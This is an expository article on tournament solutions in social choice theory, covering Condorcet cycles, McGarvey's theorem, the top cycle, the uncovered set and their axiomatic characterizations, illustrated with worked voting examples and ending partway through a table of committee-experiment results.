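# Tournament solutions: choosing when majority preferences form a cycle

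## Majority cycles and the problem of choosing from them

A tournament solution is a rule for choosing from a set of options when the only information is which option wins each head-to-head majority vote. Such rules are needed because majority preferences can form a cycle even when each voter ranks the options consistently. Suppose three voters rank three options. The first has the order abc (a on top, c at the bottom), the second bca, and the third cab. The first and third voters prefer a to b, the first and second prefer b to c, and the second and third prefer c to a. Whichever option the group chooses, two of the three voters prefer the same alternative.

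Nicolas de Condorcet published this observation, now called Condorcet's paradox, in 1785. The paradox also arises in larger groups, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* shows with a group divided into thirds. Ramon Llull had already proposed deciding by pairwise comparison in the Middle Ages, and Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll) rediscovered some of Condorcet's insights in the nineteenth century. Modern researchers know of this work largely because of the Scottish economist Duncan Black.

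### Comparisons, winners and tournaments

One option *beats* another when more voters prefer the first to the second than the reverse. When there are only two options, there is a strong case for choosing the one that beats the other. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only rule for two options that works for every possible combination of votes, treats all voters equally, treats both options equally and responds positively to votes, meaning that a voter who switches to an option never hurts it and can break a tie in its favor. Anyone who rejects majority rule between two options therefore has to give up at least one of these properties.

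With three or more options, the natural extension is to look for a *Condorcet winner*, an option that beats every other option. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* (Brandt, Dong and Peters, 2024) gives the usual reason for choosing it, which is that if the group chooses anything else, the members of some majority all prefer the same replacement and could act together to install it. A group can have at most one Condorcet winner, and in the opening example it has none.

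If the number of voters is odd and no voter ranks two options equally, every pair of options has exactly one majority winner, as in a round-robin sports competition without draws. The record of these winners is called a *tournament*. A *tournament solution* is a rule that assigns to every tournament a nonempty set of chosen options. If two tournaments have the same pattern of wins and differ only in how the options are labeled, the rule must choose the corresponding options in both.

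In their 2016 handbook chapter *Tournament Solutions*, Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein motivate this approach with a remark by the economist Kenneth Arrow that, for a rational chooser, choices between pairs determine the choice from any larger set. The usual method is to choose the best option according to the pairwise choices, but a cycle leaves no best option. Tournament solutions still use the pairwise choices but replace "best" with a weaker notion.

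A drawback of this approach is that a tournament leaves out the size of each majority. Take a hundred voters, of whom 49 rank abc, 2 rank bca and 49 rank cab. Here a beats b by 98 votes to 2, while b beats c and c beats a by 51 to 49. The tournament is the same cycle as before, so a tournament solution has to treat the two cases alike, although many people would consider the near-unanimous preference for a over b far more solid than the other two. Condorcet used such differences when he proposed resolving a cycle of three options by keeping the two largest majorities and giving up the smallest. *Stable Voting and the Splitting of Cycles* (2025) follows the same idea for longer cycles. Comparing the sizes of the majorities cannot resolve a cycle when they are all equal, as in the example that opened this section.

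### Any pattern of wins can arise

McGarvey (1953), in *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes*, proved that every pattern of pairwise majority results, including any cycle, can arise from some group of voters who each rank the alternatives from best to worst.

The proof constructs a set of voters, using only two for each pair of options. If there are five options and a is supposed to beat b, it adds one voter with the ranking abcde and another with the ranking edcab. Both put a above b, but they disagree on the other nine pairs. For example, the first puts a above c and the second puts c above a. Together they add two votes to a's lead over b and leave every other margin unchanged. The same method works for any other pair. One voter ranks the intended winner first and the intended loser second, followed by the remaining options. The other ranks the remaining options in reverse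 order, followed by the winner and then the loser. Since each such addition changes the margin for only one pair of options, one can set the result of each pair separately.

For n options there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the recipe uses n(n − 1) voters. With five options it uses twenty, and every comparison comes out 11 to 9 because the two voters added for that pair agree and the other eighteen split evenly. Adding a twenty-first voter with any ranking makes the number of voters odd without reversing any result. Since each of the ten comparisons can go either way, there are 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 tournaments on five labeled options, and the recipe can produce all of them.

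McGarvey's construction uses more voters than necessary. Richard Stearns, and later Paul Erdős and Leo Moser, showed that the number needed to produce every tournament on n options grows only in proportion to n divided by its logarithm. *Tournaments determined by three and five voters* (Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan, 2026) collects results showing that three voters can produce every tournament on up to seven options, but not every tournament on eight. *Tournaments not inducible by five voters* (Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan, 2026) reports a computer check that five voters can produce every tournament on up to twelve options, and it identifies tournaments on twenty-two options that five voters cannot produce. The smallest number of options for which five voters are not enough is still unknown.

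Kalai (2004), in *Social Indeterminacy*, extended the theorem from simple majority to a wider family of voting rules that treat the options alike, under a condition on how much voting power each individual has.

The theorem does not establish how often cycles occur, and real electorates may produce them rarely. But a rule that has to work for every group of voters must have an answer for every tournament, because any tournament can arise from some group of voters.

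### Five options and three voters

A cycle of three is too symmetric to tell one tournament solution from another. A slightly larger case does better, and it will serve as the running example from here on. There are five options, a to e, and three voters:

- voter 1 ranks them abcde
- voter 2 ranks them daebc
- voter 3 ranks them cebda

Five options make ten pairs. Reading each pair off the three rankings gives the following results.

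| Pair | Winner | Voters for the winner |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | a | 1, 2 |
| a and c | a | 1, 2 |
| a and d | d | 2, 3 |
| a and e | a | 1, 2 |
| b and c | b | 1, 2 |
| b and d | b | 1, 3 |
| b and e | e | 2, 3 |
| c and d | c | 1, 3 |
| c and e | c | 1, 3 |
| d and e | d | 1, 2 |

Option a beats b, c and e; b beats c and d; c beats d and e; d beats a and e; and e beats only b. There is no Condorcet winner. Option a comes closest, with three wins out of four, but voters 2 and 3 prefer d to a. If the group moves to d, voters 1 and 3 prefer b or c. If it then moves to b, voters 1 and 2 prefer a. A majority therefore supports each step from a to d to b and back to a.

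Every win in the table is 2 to 1, and a counting argument by Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan shows that nine of the ten had to be. Consider three options in a cycle, such as a beating b, b beating d and d beating a. A ranking contains no cycle, so each voter agrees with at most two of these results. Three voters therefore cast at most six votes for them, but three majorities of at least two votes each require at least six, so each majority must be exactly 2 to 1. The argument does not apply to a's win over e, which is not part of any three-option cycle because e beats only b, and b does not beat a. That win could have been unanimous with other voters, but here voter 3 dissents. Every margin (the number of voters on the winning side minus the number on the losing side) in this example is therefore 1, so the size of the majorities does not help in choosing.

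### Why the rules return sets

No tournament solution can always choose a single option, and the three-way cycle is enough to prove this.

If a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, a rule that ignores the options' names and always chooses at least one option must choose all three. Renaming a as b, b as c and c as a turns the results into "b beats c, c beats a and a beats b", which is the same tournament. If the rule chooses a in the original, it must choose b after the renaming, because a is now called b. Since the tournament is the same, it must also choose b in the original. Renaming once more shows that it must choose c, and the same argument works if the rule is first assumed to choose b or c.

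Even a rule that uses the full rankings cannot find a single winner here if it treats all voters alike and all candidates alike. Holliday, Norman and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting*, consider the same three ballots, abc, bca and cab. Renaming a as b, b as c and c as a turns them into bca, cab and abc. These are the same ballots cast by different voters, so the rule must declare a three-way tie. To get a single winner, the group has to use something other than the voters' preferences, such as a chair's casting vote, an order of precedence among the options, or a coin toss.

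A tournament solution therefore returns a set, a shortlist of defensible choices, and leaves the final pick to some further step. A rule that always shortlisted every option would meet this definition but be useless. The question is how short the list can be when symmetry does not dictate its length, as in the running example. Only a has three wins and only e has one, so no renaming that preserves the results can move either of them. The other three, b, c and d, each have two wins, but b beats both c and d, and c beats d, so they cannot trade places either. A rule could therefore return a single option here without favoring one option over an equivalent one. The five main solutions (the top cycle, the uncovered set, the Banks set, the minimal covering set and the bipartisan set) differ in their reasoning about whether it should, and partly in their answers.

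### Three properties to ask of a rule

Many rules satisfy the definition of a tournament solution, so theorists compare them by further properties. Below, S(T) is the set that the rule S chooses from the tournament T.

*Monotonicity*, the least demanding of them, requires that a chosen option stay chosen when it starts to beat more options and nothing else changes. A chess player in line for a prize should not lose it because a game recorded as a loss turns out to have been a win. Formally, let T and T′ be two tournaments on the same options that agree on every pair not involving a, and let a beat in T′ everything that it beats in T. If a is in S(T), then a must be in S(T′). In their handbook chapter, Brandt and colleagues describe this as one of the weakest conceivable versions of monotonicity for rules that return sets. It protects only the option that has improved, so other options may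 enter or leave the chosen set.

The second property, *stability*, compares choices from different menus, where a menu is any selection of the options. A familiar condition for a single rational person is that an option chosen from a large menu should also be chosen from any smaller menu that contains it. Majority voting cannot satisfy this condition, whichever rule is used for cycles. Holliday and colleagues point out that in the three-way cycle, fairness requires b to be in the chosen set, but two out of three voters prefer a to b, so b is not chosen when the menu shrinks to a and b.

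Brandt and Harrenstein (2009), in *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability*, responded by placing the condition on the chosen set as a whole instead of on its members one by one. A rule is stable when it chooses a set from each of two menus exactly when it chooses that set from the two combined. In symbols, for any menus B and C and any set X contained in both,

X = S(B) and X = S(C) if and only if X = S(B ∪ C).

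Read from right to left, the condition implies that deleting rejected options does not change the choice. Suppose the rule chooses X from a menu B, and let C be B without some of the rejected options. The two menus combined are B, so the rule must also choose X from C. Read from left to right, the condition implies that if the rule chooses X from each of two menus, it also chooses X from the combined menu. Brandt and Harrenstein's everyday example of an inconsistent choice is a diner who picks apple pie over brownies, then switches to the brownies on hearing that there is also chocolate mousse.

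Unlike the older condition, stability is compatible with the three-way cycle. The rule chooses all three options from the full menu, including c, so stability allows the result to change when c is removed. *On the Structure of Stable Tournament Solutions* (Brandt, Seedig and colleagues, 2020) loosely describes the property as a chosen set that stays the same when unchosen options are added or removed. Stability is still a much stronger requirement than monotonicity because it links the choices from every possible menu.

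The third property concerns near-copies of an option. Nicolaus Tideman, who studied the problem in the 1980s, recalled winning a grade-school election by nominating his opponent's best friend (retold in Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025, *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency*). A rule open to this trick gives an advantage to whoever controls the list of options. The danger is greatest where copies are very easy to make. Berker and colleagues mention, for example, drafts of a text and slightly different versions of an AI model.

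Ruling out the trick first requires a definition of a group of similar options that uses only wins and losses. Under the standard definition, options form such a group if every option outside it either beats all of them or loses to all of them. Two options that every voter ranks next to each other always form such a group, but two options can also form one without being adjacent in every ranking. For example, if three voters rank the options xzy, yxz and xyz, x and y both beat z, even though the first voter ranks z between them.

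*Composition-consistency* then requires the rule to choose the best members of the best groups. When the options are split into groups of this kind, the groups themselves form a smaller tournament, because all the members of a group fare alike against outsiders. Applying the rule to that tournament selects the winning groups, and applying it again inside each winning group selects the final options. These must be exactly the options the rule chooses from the original tournament, however the options are split into such groups.

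For example, suppose a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. Replace a with two versions, a₁ and a₂, each of which beats b and loses to c, and let a₁ beat a₂. The three groups still form a cycle, so all three win. Within the first group, a rule that respects majority choice between two options picks a₁. If the rule is also composition-consistent, it must return a₁, b and c. Adding a₂ has neither helped nor hurt the a group, and a₂ is not chosen merely because a₁ is. Berker and colleagues stress this last point because a more familiar condition, independence of clones, does not guarantee it. Independence of clones prevents the addition of a copy from changing the chances of its group or of any other alternative, but leaves open which member of a winning group the rule should choose.

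## The top cycle, or Smith set

A nonempty set of options is *dominant* if every option in it beats every option outside it. A Condorcet winner forms a dominant set by itself. The set of all options is also dominant, because no options lie outside it. Every tournament therefore has at least one dominant set, and the smallest is called the *top cycle*.

The top cycle has many names because several people arrived at it separately. Good (1971), in *A note on condorcet sets*, called it the Condorcet set. In a 1973 paper, John Smith required only that a group prefer the members of any dominant set to the outsiders. In 1977, Peter Fishburn narrowed the requirement to the smallest such set and credited the principle to Smith. Brandt and Lederer (2021), in *Characterizing the Top Cycle via Strategyproofness*, list two more names, Amartya Sen's "weak closure maximality" and Thomas Schwartz's "GETCHA".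 A variant, the Schwartz set, differs from the top cycle only when some majority votes are tied.

### Two definitions of one set

The definition assumes that a tournament cannot have two different smallest dominant sets, which Brandt and Lederer prove as follows. Suppose neither of two dominant sets, X and Y, contained the other. Then some x in X would not be in Y, and some y in Y would not be in X. x would beat y because X is dominant, and y would beat x because Y is dominant, which is impossible. So of any two dominant sets, one contains the other, and the top cycle is the dominant set contained in all the others.

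The top cycle never has exactly two members. If it did, one of the two would beat the other as well as every outsider, so it would be a Condorcet winner and the top cycle would contain it alone. The top cycle is therefore either a single Condorcet winner or a set of at least three options.

Under the second definition, the top cycle consists of the options that reach every other option. One option *reaches* another if it beats the other directly or through a path of wins, in which each option beats the next. In the running example, e beats only b, but b beats c and d, and d beats a, so e reaches all four rivals.

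The two definitions agree. Let D be the smallest dominant set. No option outside D can reach a member of D, because somewhere along the path an option outside D would have to beat one inside it. So only members of D can reach everything. Now suppose some member x cannot reach every other option. Each option x cannot reach must beat x and everything x reaches, since otherwise x could reach it. The unreachable options therefore form a dominant set that excludes x. But every dominant set contains D, and x is in D, so x must be able to reach every other option.

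*Minimal Stable Sets in Tournaments* (Brandt, 2008) equivalently describes the top cycle as the smallest set whose members all beat any alternative added from outside. Weaker conditions for excluding an outside alternative produce smaller sets, including the minimal covering set.

### Finding the top cycle

Every member of the top cycle has more wins than every outsider. If k of the n options are members, each member beats all n − k outsiders. An outsider can beat only other outsiders, so it has at most n − k − 1 wins. The options with the most wins are therefore in the top cycle.

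Brandt and colleagues use this fact as the starting point of a simple procedure:

1. Count the wins and start with the options that have the most.
2. Add every option that beats something already in the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until no option outside the set beats one inside it.

Each added option must belong to the top cycle, because nothing outside the top cycle beats a member of it. When the additions stop, every option in the set beats every option outside it, so the set is dominant. The procedure takes time linear in the number of pairwise results.

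In the running example it starts from a, the only option with three wins.

| Set so far | Options outside that beat a member |
|---|---|
| a | d, which beats a |
| a, d | b and c, which both beat d |
| a, b, c, d | e, which beats b |
| a, b, c, d, e | none |

The top cycle contains every option on the menu, so it does not narrow the choice. *On Locally Rationalizable Social Choice Functions* (Brandt and Dong, 2022) describes the top cycle as the options that have no losses left after ignoring every win that lies on a cycle. Here all ten wins lie on cycles. Even a's win over e, which belongs to no cycle of three options, lies on a cycle of four: a beats e, e beats b, b beats d and d beats a. Ignoring all ten wins leaves every option without a loss, so all of them are chosen.

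### The case for choosing from it

Every member of the top cycle beats every alternative outside it. If an outsider is chosen, the usual argument for a Condorcet winner therefore applies to each member, since a majority would rather have that member. After a switch to any member, no majority would prefer to move to an outsider.

*Choice functions and hard choices* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2021) discusses an example from the economist Rajat Deb in which three options form a cycle and each beats a fourth. There is no Condorcet winner, but it would be odd to conclude that the group has no reason to prefer any option to any other. Schwartz and Deb argued that a chooser can justifiably pick any of the three. The paper builds on this view in its account of hard choices, which are situations in which an agent cannot make a justifiable choice. Under the conditions it sets out, a choice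 is hard only if there are options the agent cannot compare, so a cycle alone does not make it hard.

This argument is a convincing reason to reject the fourth option, but a weaker reason to accept everything in the top cycle, because it treats a path of wins as equivalent to a direct win. This makes no difference in Deb's example, where the three options in the cycle are in identical positions. In the running example, it makes e as justifiable as a, although a beats e and has two more wins.

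### Bordes's axiom and its successors

Georges Bordes gave the top cycle an axiomatic foundation in 1976. He took majority choice between two options as given and asked how it should extend to larger menus. His main condition, written β+ ("beta plus"), compares a menu A with a smaller menu B inside it. If at least one of the options chosen from A is in B, then everything chosen from B must also be chosen from A. In symbols, for B ⊆ A,

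if S(A) ∩ B ≠ ∅, then S(B) ⊆ S(A).

Dong (2021), in *Local Rationalizability and Choice Consistency*, illustrates the condition with a man buying a car. Offered a BMW and a Citroën, he picks the BMW. A Dacia then comes on the market, and at least one of the first two cars is still among his best choices. The BMW should then be among them, because he picked it over the Citroën.

Bordes proved that the top cycle is the finest rule that satisfies β+ and follows the majority on pairs, meaning that any other such rule chooses at least everything in the top cycle. To see why, suppose a rule of this kind chooses y from a menu that also contains an option x that beats y. The smaller menu of just x and y contains the chosen option y, and the majority choice from it is x, so β+ requires the rule to choose x from the full menu as well. The chosen set must therefore include everything that beats one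 of its members, which is the condition that ends the procedure above. Such a set is dominant, so it contains the top cycle.

The top cycle satisfies β+. If x is in the top cycle of the smaller menu, it reaches everything there, including some option in the top cycle of the larger menu. That option reaches everything on the larger menu, so x does too.

The word "finest" is needed because β+ also permits very uninformative rules. For example, it permits a rule that follows the majority on pairs and chooses everything from any larger menu, even when there is a Condorcet winner. More importantly, the theorem identifies a specific condition that critics of the top cycle can dispute. In the running example, β+ and majority choice on pairs together force a rule to choose all five options, so anyone who thinks that e should not be chosen has to reject β+. Bordes defended β+ by arguing that choices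 from large menus should depend positively on choices from pairs, but many weaker conditions would also fit that description. After working through a series of such conditions, Dong admits that the intuitive reasoning became "more and more far fetched" by the time it reached β+.

Later characterizations use other conditions. Ehlers and Sprumont (2008), in *Weakened WARP and top-cycle choice rules*, require that a chooser who selects x and rejects y in one situation never select y and reject x in another. The top cycle meets this requirement because it can include x and leave out y only if x beats y. Together with some other simple axioms, the requirement characterizes the top cycle.

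Van Hees and colleagues need only two conditions to single out the top cycle, without comparing it with other rules to find the finest. The first is that if every option in a group A beats every option in a group B, the choice from the two groups combined must come from A. This keeps the choice inside the top cycle. The second is that if x is chosen from A, and some option in A is chosen from B, then x must be chosen from A and B combined. For example, if x beats y and y beats z, then x is the choice from {x, y} and y is the choice from {y, z}, so x must be among the choices from all three. Repeating this step along longer paths shows that the rule must choose every option that reaches all the others, and so every member of the top cycle. Like β+, the second condition makes an indirect path of wins enough for an option to be chosen.

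Brandt and Lederer take a different approach and derive the top cycle mainly from the requirement that voters cannot gain by misreporting their preferences.

### An option that every voter ranks below another

The main objection to the top cycle is that it can include an option even when every voter prefers the same other option to it. Three voters and four options are enough to show this:

- voter 1 ranks them abcd
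- voter 2 ranks them dabc
- voter 3 ranks them bcda

Here a beats b and c, b beats c and d, c beats d, and d beats a. All three voters prefer b to c, and the other five results are 2 to 1. But c still reaches every other option, because c beats d, d beats a and a beats b, so all four options are in the top cycle.

All three voters prefer b to c, so it is hard to see how c could be a defensible choice. The path that puts c in the top cycle also shows how majority votes could lead the group from b to c. Starting at b, a majority would vote to move to a, then a majority to move to d, and then a majority to move to c, leaving all three voters worse off. A path of majority wins from c to b is therefore no evidence that c is a reasonable alternative to b.

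The top cycle also violates composition-consistency in this example. Options b and c form a group of similar options, because a beats both and both beat d. A composition-consistent rule would choose only b from that group and return a, b and d, but the top cycle also includes c.

Brandt and Lederer acknowledge this as the main disadvantage of the top cycle but consider it tolerable because it should seldom arise in practice. The more voters there are, the less likely they are to agree unanimously about any pair. Most real elections also appear to have a Condorcet winner, and the top cycle then contains only that winner. This defense is fair for large elections but much weaker for a panel of three or five judges, where unanimous agreement on a pair is common.

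They also point out that this can be remedied by removing every option that all voters rank below the same other option, then finding the top cycle of the rest. In the example, this removes c and leaves the cycle of a, b and d. The remedy requires the voters' rankings, not just the tournament.

Removing unanimously inferior options before finding the top cycle, rather than after, can also eliminate options that were in the top cycle only because they beat the inferior ones. Suppose three voters rank five options vwxyz, yzwvx and zwxyv. All three prefer w to x. The top cycle contains all five options, but v is in it only because it beats x. Removing x afterwards leaves v, w, y and z. If x is removed first, v has no wins left, and the top cycle is w, y and z. Removing inferior options first doesn't change the top cycle in the running example, where every win is 2 to 1 and so no option is unanimously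 inferior to another.

Another reply is that the top cycle is meant only as a first filter. Van Hees and colleagues note that treating a choice rule as the first of two steps is familiar in the theory of rational choice. On this reading, the rule excludes some options without recommending the rest, and its exclusions are hard to dispute because every remaining option beats every excluded one. Many voting rules confine their final choice to the top cycle. This property is known as Smith consistency, and researchers now also look for it in methods of training language models.

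The reply succeeds only if the second step can distinguish between the remaining options, since a lottery with equal chances would pick c a quarter of the time in the four-option example. The top cycle is also of little use as a filter when it removes nothing, as in both the four-option example and the running example. This happens in large tournaments too. *Robust Bounds on Choosing from Large Tournaments* (2018) proves that the top cycle of a large random tournament almost always contains every option, provided that no result is too close to certain.

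## The uncovered set

In the top cycle, a path of wins of any length counts as much as a direct win, which is how e gets into it in the running example. The uncovered set is instead based on comparing two options' full records. One option *covers* another when it beats that option and everything that option beats. The *uncovered set* consists of the options that no other option covers.

In the running example, e beats only b. Option a beats both e and b, so a covers e. No other option covers another. For instance, a beats b but does not cover it, because b beats d and a does not. The uncovered set is therefore a, b, c and d.

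Peter Fishburn (1977) and Nicholas Miller (1980) independently proposed the uncovered set. *Uncovered Sets* (Duggan 2011) traces the idea to Donald Gillies's 1959 work on cooperative games. Miller assumed an odd number of voters with strict preferences. If votes can tie, the definition splits into several versions, which *Alternate Definitions of the Covering Relation* (Duggan and Miller 2006) compares.

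The case against a covered option is that another option does at least as well in every contest. Everything that beats a also beats e, because a beats everything that loses to e. A majority would support moving from e to a, and only d beats a, whereas a, c and d all beat e. *The uncovered set and its applications* (Bianco, Kam and colleagues, 2017) quotes a similar argument about elections that Gary Cox made in 1987. Cox argued that a candidate has no reason to adopt a platform if another platform does at least as well against everything an opponent might propose and better against some of it.

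Covering cannot form a cycle. If x covers y and y covers z, then x beats everything y beats, which includes z and everything z beats, so x covers z. In a cycle, an option would therefore cover itself, which is impossible. This means that the uncovered set always has a member and that, for every rejected option, some member of the set covers it. One can find that member by moving from the rejected option to an option that covers it, and repeating until nothing covers the option reached.

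### Reaching every rival in two steps

An option is uncovered exactly when, for each rival, it beats either that rival or some third option that beats the rival.

To prove this, let y be any option that beats x. If y also beats everything x beats, then y covers x, and x has no two-step route to y. Otherwise, x beats some option z that y does not beat. Every pair has a winner, so z beats y, and x reaches y in two steps through z. Therefore, x is uncovered exactly when it has a two-step route to every option that beats it.

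The table below counts the routes of one or two steps in the running example.

| From | to a | to b | to c | to d | to e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| b | 1 | – | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| c | 1 | 1 | – | 1 | 2 |
| d | 1 | 2 | 1 | – | 2 |
| e | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |

The single zero rules out e, whose shortest path to a takes three steps, from e to b to d to a. A path of any length is enough for the top cycle, but the uncovered set allows at most two steps. Since every uncovered option reaches all the others, the uncovered set always lies inside the top cycle.

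The limit of two steps follows from the definition of covering, although it may look arbitrary when read as a rule about paths. The argument for that definition is based on the records of two options, not on paths.

The result means that in a committee voting on one proposal at a time, supporters of an uncovered option can replace any current policy with it in at most two votes if everyone votes for the option they prefer in each pairing. Either their option beats the current policy directly, or they first propose something that beats the current policy and then propose their own option against that. Miller also showed that when voters look ahead to later votes, the standard procedure for voting on amendments still leads to a decision in the uncovered set.

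### Options that every voter ranks below another

The main objection to the top cycle was that it can include an option even when every voter prefers the same other option. The uncovered set never includes such an option. If every voter prefers x to y, then x beats y. Any voter who prefers y to a third option z also prefers x to z, so x beats every option that y beats. Therefore x covers y.

In the earlier example with the rankings abcd, dabc and bcda, the uncovered set consists of a, b and d. It excludes c, which every voter ranks below b. Unlike Brandt and Lederer's remedy for the top cycle, the uncovered set can be computed from the tournament alone.

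One option can cover another even when the voters disagree about the two. In the running example a covers e, yet voter 3, with the ranking cebda, prefers e to a. The uncovered set excludes e anyway. Brandt and Geist (2016), in *Finding Strategyproof Social Choice Functions via SAT Solving*, proved that no tournament solution can keep e and still never return a unanimously inferior option. Whenever x covers y in a tournament, some other group of voters produces the same tournament and unanimously prefers x to y. A tournament solution uses only the tournament, so it must return the same options for both groups. It therefore has to reject every covered option if it is never to return a unanimously inferior one. This makes the uncovered set the largest tournament solution that never returns a unanimously inferior option.

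Their proof constructs the second group with a variant of McGarvey's method. For the running example, it needs twelve voters, all of whom rank a above e.

1. For each of b, c and d, find the order in which the tournament places that option relative to a and e. These orders are aeb, ace and dae.
2. For each order, add two voters. For aeb they are aebcd and dcaeb, which agree about a, e and b and disagree about every other pair.
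3. For each result among b, c and d, add two more voters. For b's win over c they are bcaed and daebc, which agree that b is above c and a above e and disagree about everything else.

All twelve voters prefer a to e, and they decide each of the other nine pairs by 7 to 5, in the direction of the original tournament. Adding a thirteenth voter who also ranks a above e makes the number of voters odd without reversing any result. The first step would fail only if some option beat a and lost to e, since no ranking with a above e could agree with both results. No such option exists, because a covers e.

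The theorem applies to rules that use only wins and losses. A group that also knows the voters' rankings could reasonably keep e for the original three voters and reject it for the thirteen.

### Removing a rejected option

The uncovered set violates stability, as the running example shows. The rule rejects e, so stability requires that removing e leave the choice unchanged. Without e, a beats b and c, b beats c and d, c beats d, and d beats a. Option c now beats only d. Since b beats both c and d, b covers c, and the rule chooses only a, b and d.

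The change occurs because option c's only route to b in the route table runs through e. So c is in the uncovered set only because it beats e, which the same rule rejects. This is an awkward defense of c, and it also lets whoever draws up the menu exclude c by leaving out e.

One repair is to apply the rule repeatedly to its own result until it eliminates nothing more. Here the second application leaves a, b and d, which form a cycle, and a third changes nothing. But Brandt and colleagues point out that rules built this way often lose monotonicity.

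The uncovered set is monotonic. If x starts to beat more options and nothing else changes, x can still reach every rival it could reach before in one or two steps. Repetition removes this guarantee because later rounds depend on which options were eliminated earlier, and an improvement in x's record can change that. Suppose y covers w, and both beat x. If x now starts to beat y, w has a two-step route to y through x, so y no longer covers w. The extra win has helped w, which still beats x, to survive the first round, and x may face a harder field later. Monotonicity is such a weak requirement that it is not worth giving up for a shorter list. The minimal covering set uses covering differently, by testing each excluded option against the set of chosen ones.

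### Counting wins

A simpler idea is to choose whichever options win most often. An option's *Copeland score* is the number of options it beats, and the Copeland set contains those with the highest score. In the running example, the set contains only a, which has three wins.

An option with the most wins is always uncovered. If x covers y, then x beats y and everything y beats, so y cannot have the most wins. Counting wins is therefore a quick way to find at least one uncovered option.

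Using the score as the rule is a problem because the score depends on how many similar options are on the menu. Suppose we replace d in the running example with three versions, d₁, d₂ and d₃. Each beats a and e and loses to b and c, as d did. Among themselves, d₁ beats d₂, d₂ beats d₃ and d₃ beats d₁. The scores change as follows.

| Option | Wins before | Wins after |
|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 3 |
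| b | 2 | 4 |
| c | 2 | 4 |
| d, or each version of it | 2 | 3 |
| e | 1 | 1 |

Option a still wins every contest it used to win, but b and c now have the highest scores because each gets three wins where it used to get one. Supporters of b could therefore displace a by nominating variants of an option that b beats.

The uncovered set does not allow this. After the change it contains a, b, c and the three versions of d, so the same groups win as before. The rule is composition-consistent in general because all members of a group of similar options have the same results against outsiders. An outsider that covers one member therefore covers them all, and one member covers another exactly when it would if the outsiders were removed.

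### Moulin's characterization

In 1986, Hervé Moulin derived the uncovered set from a condition on menus much milder than the one that leads to the top cycle. The condition, called γ (gamma), requires that if a rule chooses an option from each of two menus, it also choose that option from the two menus combined. In Brandt and colleagues' statement of Moulin's theorem, the uncovered set is the smallest tournament solution satisfying γ. The theorem, like Bordes's, requires the rule to follow the majority when there are only two options.

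The proof takes an uncovered option x and compares it with each rival y. If x beats y, the rule chooses x from the menu of those two. If y beats x, then by the two-step result x beats some z that beats y, so the three form a cycle. A tournament solution must choose all three options in such a cycle, so it chooses x from that menu. Together these small menus contain every option, so applying γ repeatedly shows that the rule must choose x from the full menu. Every rule of this kind therefore chooses every uncovered option.

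The uncovered set satisfies γ because if x reaches everything on each of two menus in at most two steps, it also does so on the combined menu.

The condition that van Hees and colleagues used to single out the top cycle is stronger, because it applies even when the rule chooses x from only one of the two menus, as long as the rule chooses some option of that menu from the other. In the running example, the stronger condition forces the rule to choose e, but γ does not. The rule does not have to choose e from any menu of two or three options that includes a, because e loses to a and no cycle of three includes them both.

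Condition γ forces the rule to choose c, because any tournament solution must choose c from the menu of b, c and e, which form a cycle. Someone who objects that c should not benefit from beating the rejected e must therefore give up γ. Under γ, an option good enough for each of two menus is good enough for both together. That idea is appealing, but so is the idea that options the group has rejected should not affect the outcome. For this tournament, a rule that follows the majority on pairs cannot satisfy both.

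Moulin also compared the uncovered set with the Copeland set, which lies inside it. He preferred a third rule, which he derived from how farsighted voters work through an agenda, and did not consider the Copeland set better just because it is smaller.

### Computing it

The uncovered set can be computed from a matrix M that has a 1 in row x and column y if x beats y, and a 0 otherwise. The entry of M² in row x and column y is the number of two-step routes from x to y, so M² + M counts all routes of one or two steps. An option is uncovered exactly when its row in this sum has no zero outside the diagonal. For the running example, the sum matches the route table above, where only e's row has such a zero.

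The straightforward method takes time proportional to n³ for n options, which is fast enough for menus of ordinary size. For very large tournaments, the running time depends on the speed of matrix multiplication. Brandt and colleagues' handbook chapter gives a running time of about n<sup>2.38</sup>, the best known when they wrote it. In October 2026 OpenAI published a faster way to multiply matrices, with an exponent of 9/4, and outside researchers have since re-proved it. Andreas Maier reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026) that OpenAI proved in November that no method can have a smaller exponent, and formalized the exponent in the proof checker Lean. With the faster multiplication, finding the uncovered set takes about n<sup>2.25</sup> time.

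These figures assume that there are few enough options to list. *Majoritarian Assignment Rules* (2026) studies groups voting on how to assign objects to people, where each complete assignment is an option. The uncovered set can then be exponentially large, and according to the paper, probably no method can return the whole set in a reasonable time.

### Committee experiments

Several political scientists have tested whether real groups end up in the uncovered set. They model policies as points on a plane, where each voter has an ideal point and prefers policies closer to it. Majorities almost always cycle in this model, and theorems by Richard McKelvey and Norman Schofield from the 1970s show that a sequence of majority votes can then lead from any policy to any other. A prediction based on the top cycle would therefore exclude almost nothing. The uncovered set is usually smaller and lies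 near the center of the voters' ideal points, but for years nobody could locate it except in the simplest cases. In 1986 McKelvey suggested laying a fine grid over the plane and checking the two-step condition at each point. Bianco and his coauthors did this in 2004, once ordinary computers could handle it.

They first went back to committee experiments that Morris Fiorina and Charles Plott published in 1978. Fiorina and Plott compared sixteen theories of what a committee would choose and rejected twelve. In the series that puzzled them most, 12 of 15 committees chose a policy inside the uncovered set, and one more came very close.

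Bianco, Lynch and colleagues (2008) then ran their own experiments, reported in *The Constrained Instability of Majority Rule*. They gave each participant an ideal point and paid them less the further the committee's decision was from it. Voting began from a policy that was worse for everyone than certain other policies. A randomly selected participant proposed a point, the committee accepted or rejected it by majority vote, and a second vote decided whether to continue or stop. The last proposal to win a majority became the decision. Some committees had five members, who could send each other unlimited anonymous messages by computer. Others had 35 members, who used pencil and paper and could communicate little or not at all. The researchers tested each committee size with two arrangements of ideal points, which put the uncovered set in different places.

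The later chapter by Bianco and colleagues reports 103 sessions. A near miss means a decision within one grid unit of the set.

| Committee | Sessions | Inside | Inside or near miss |
|---|---|---|---|
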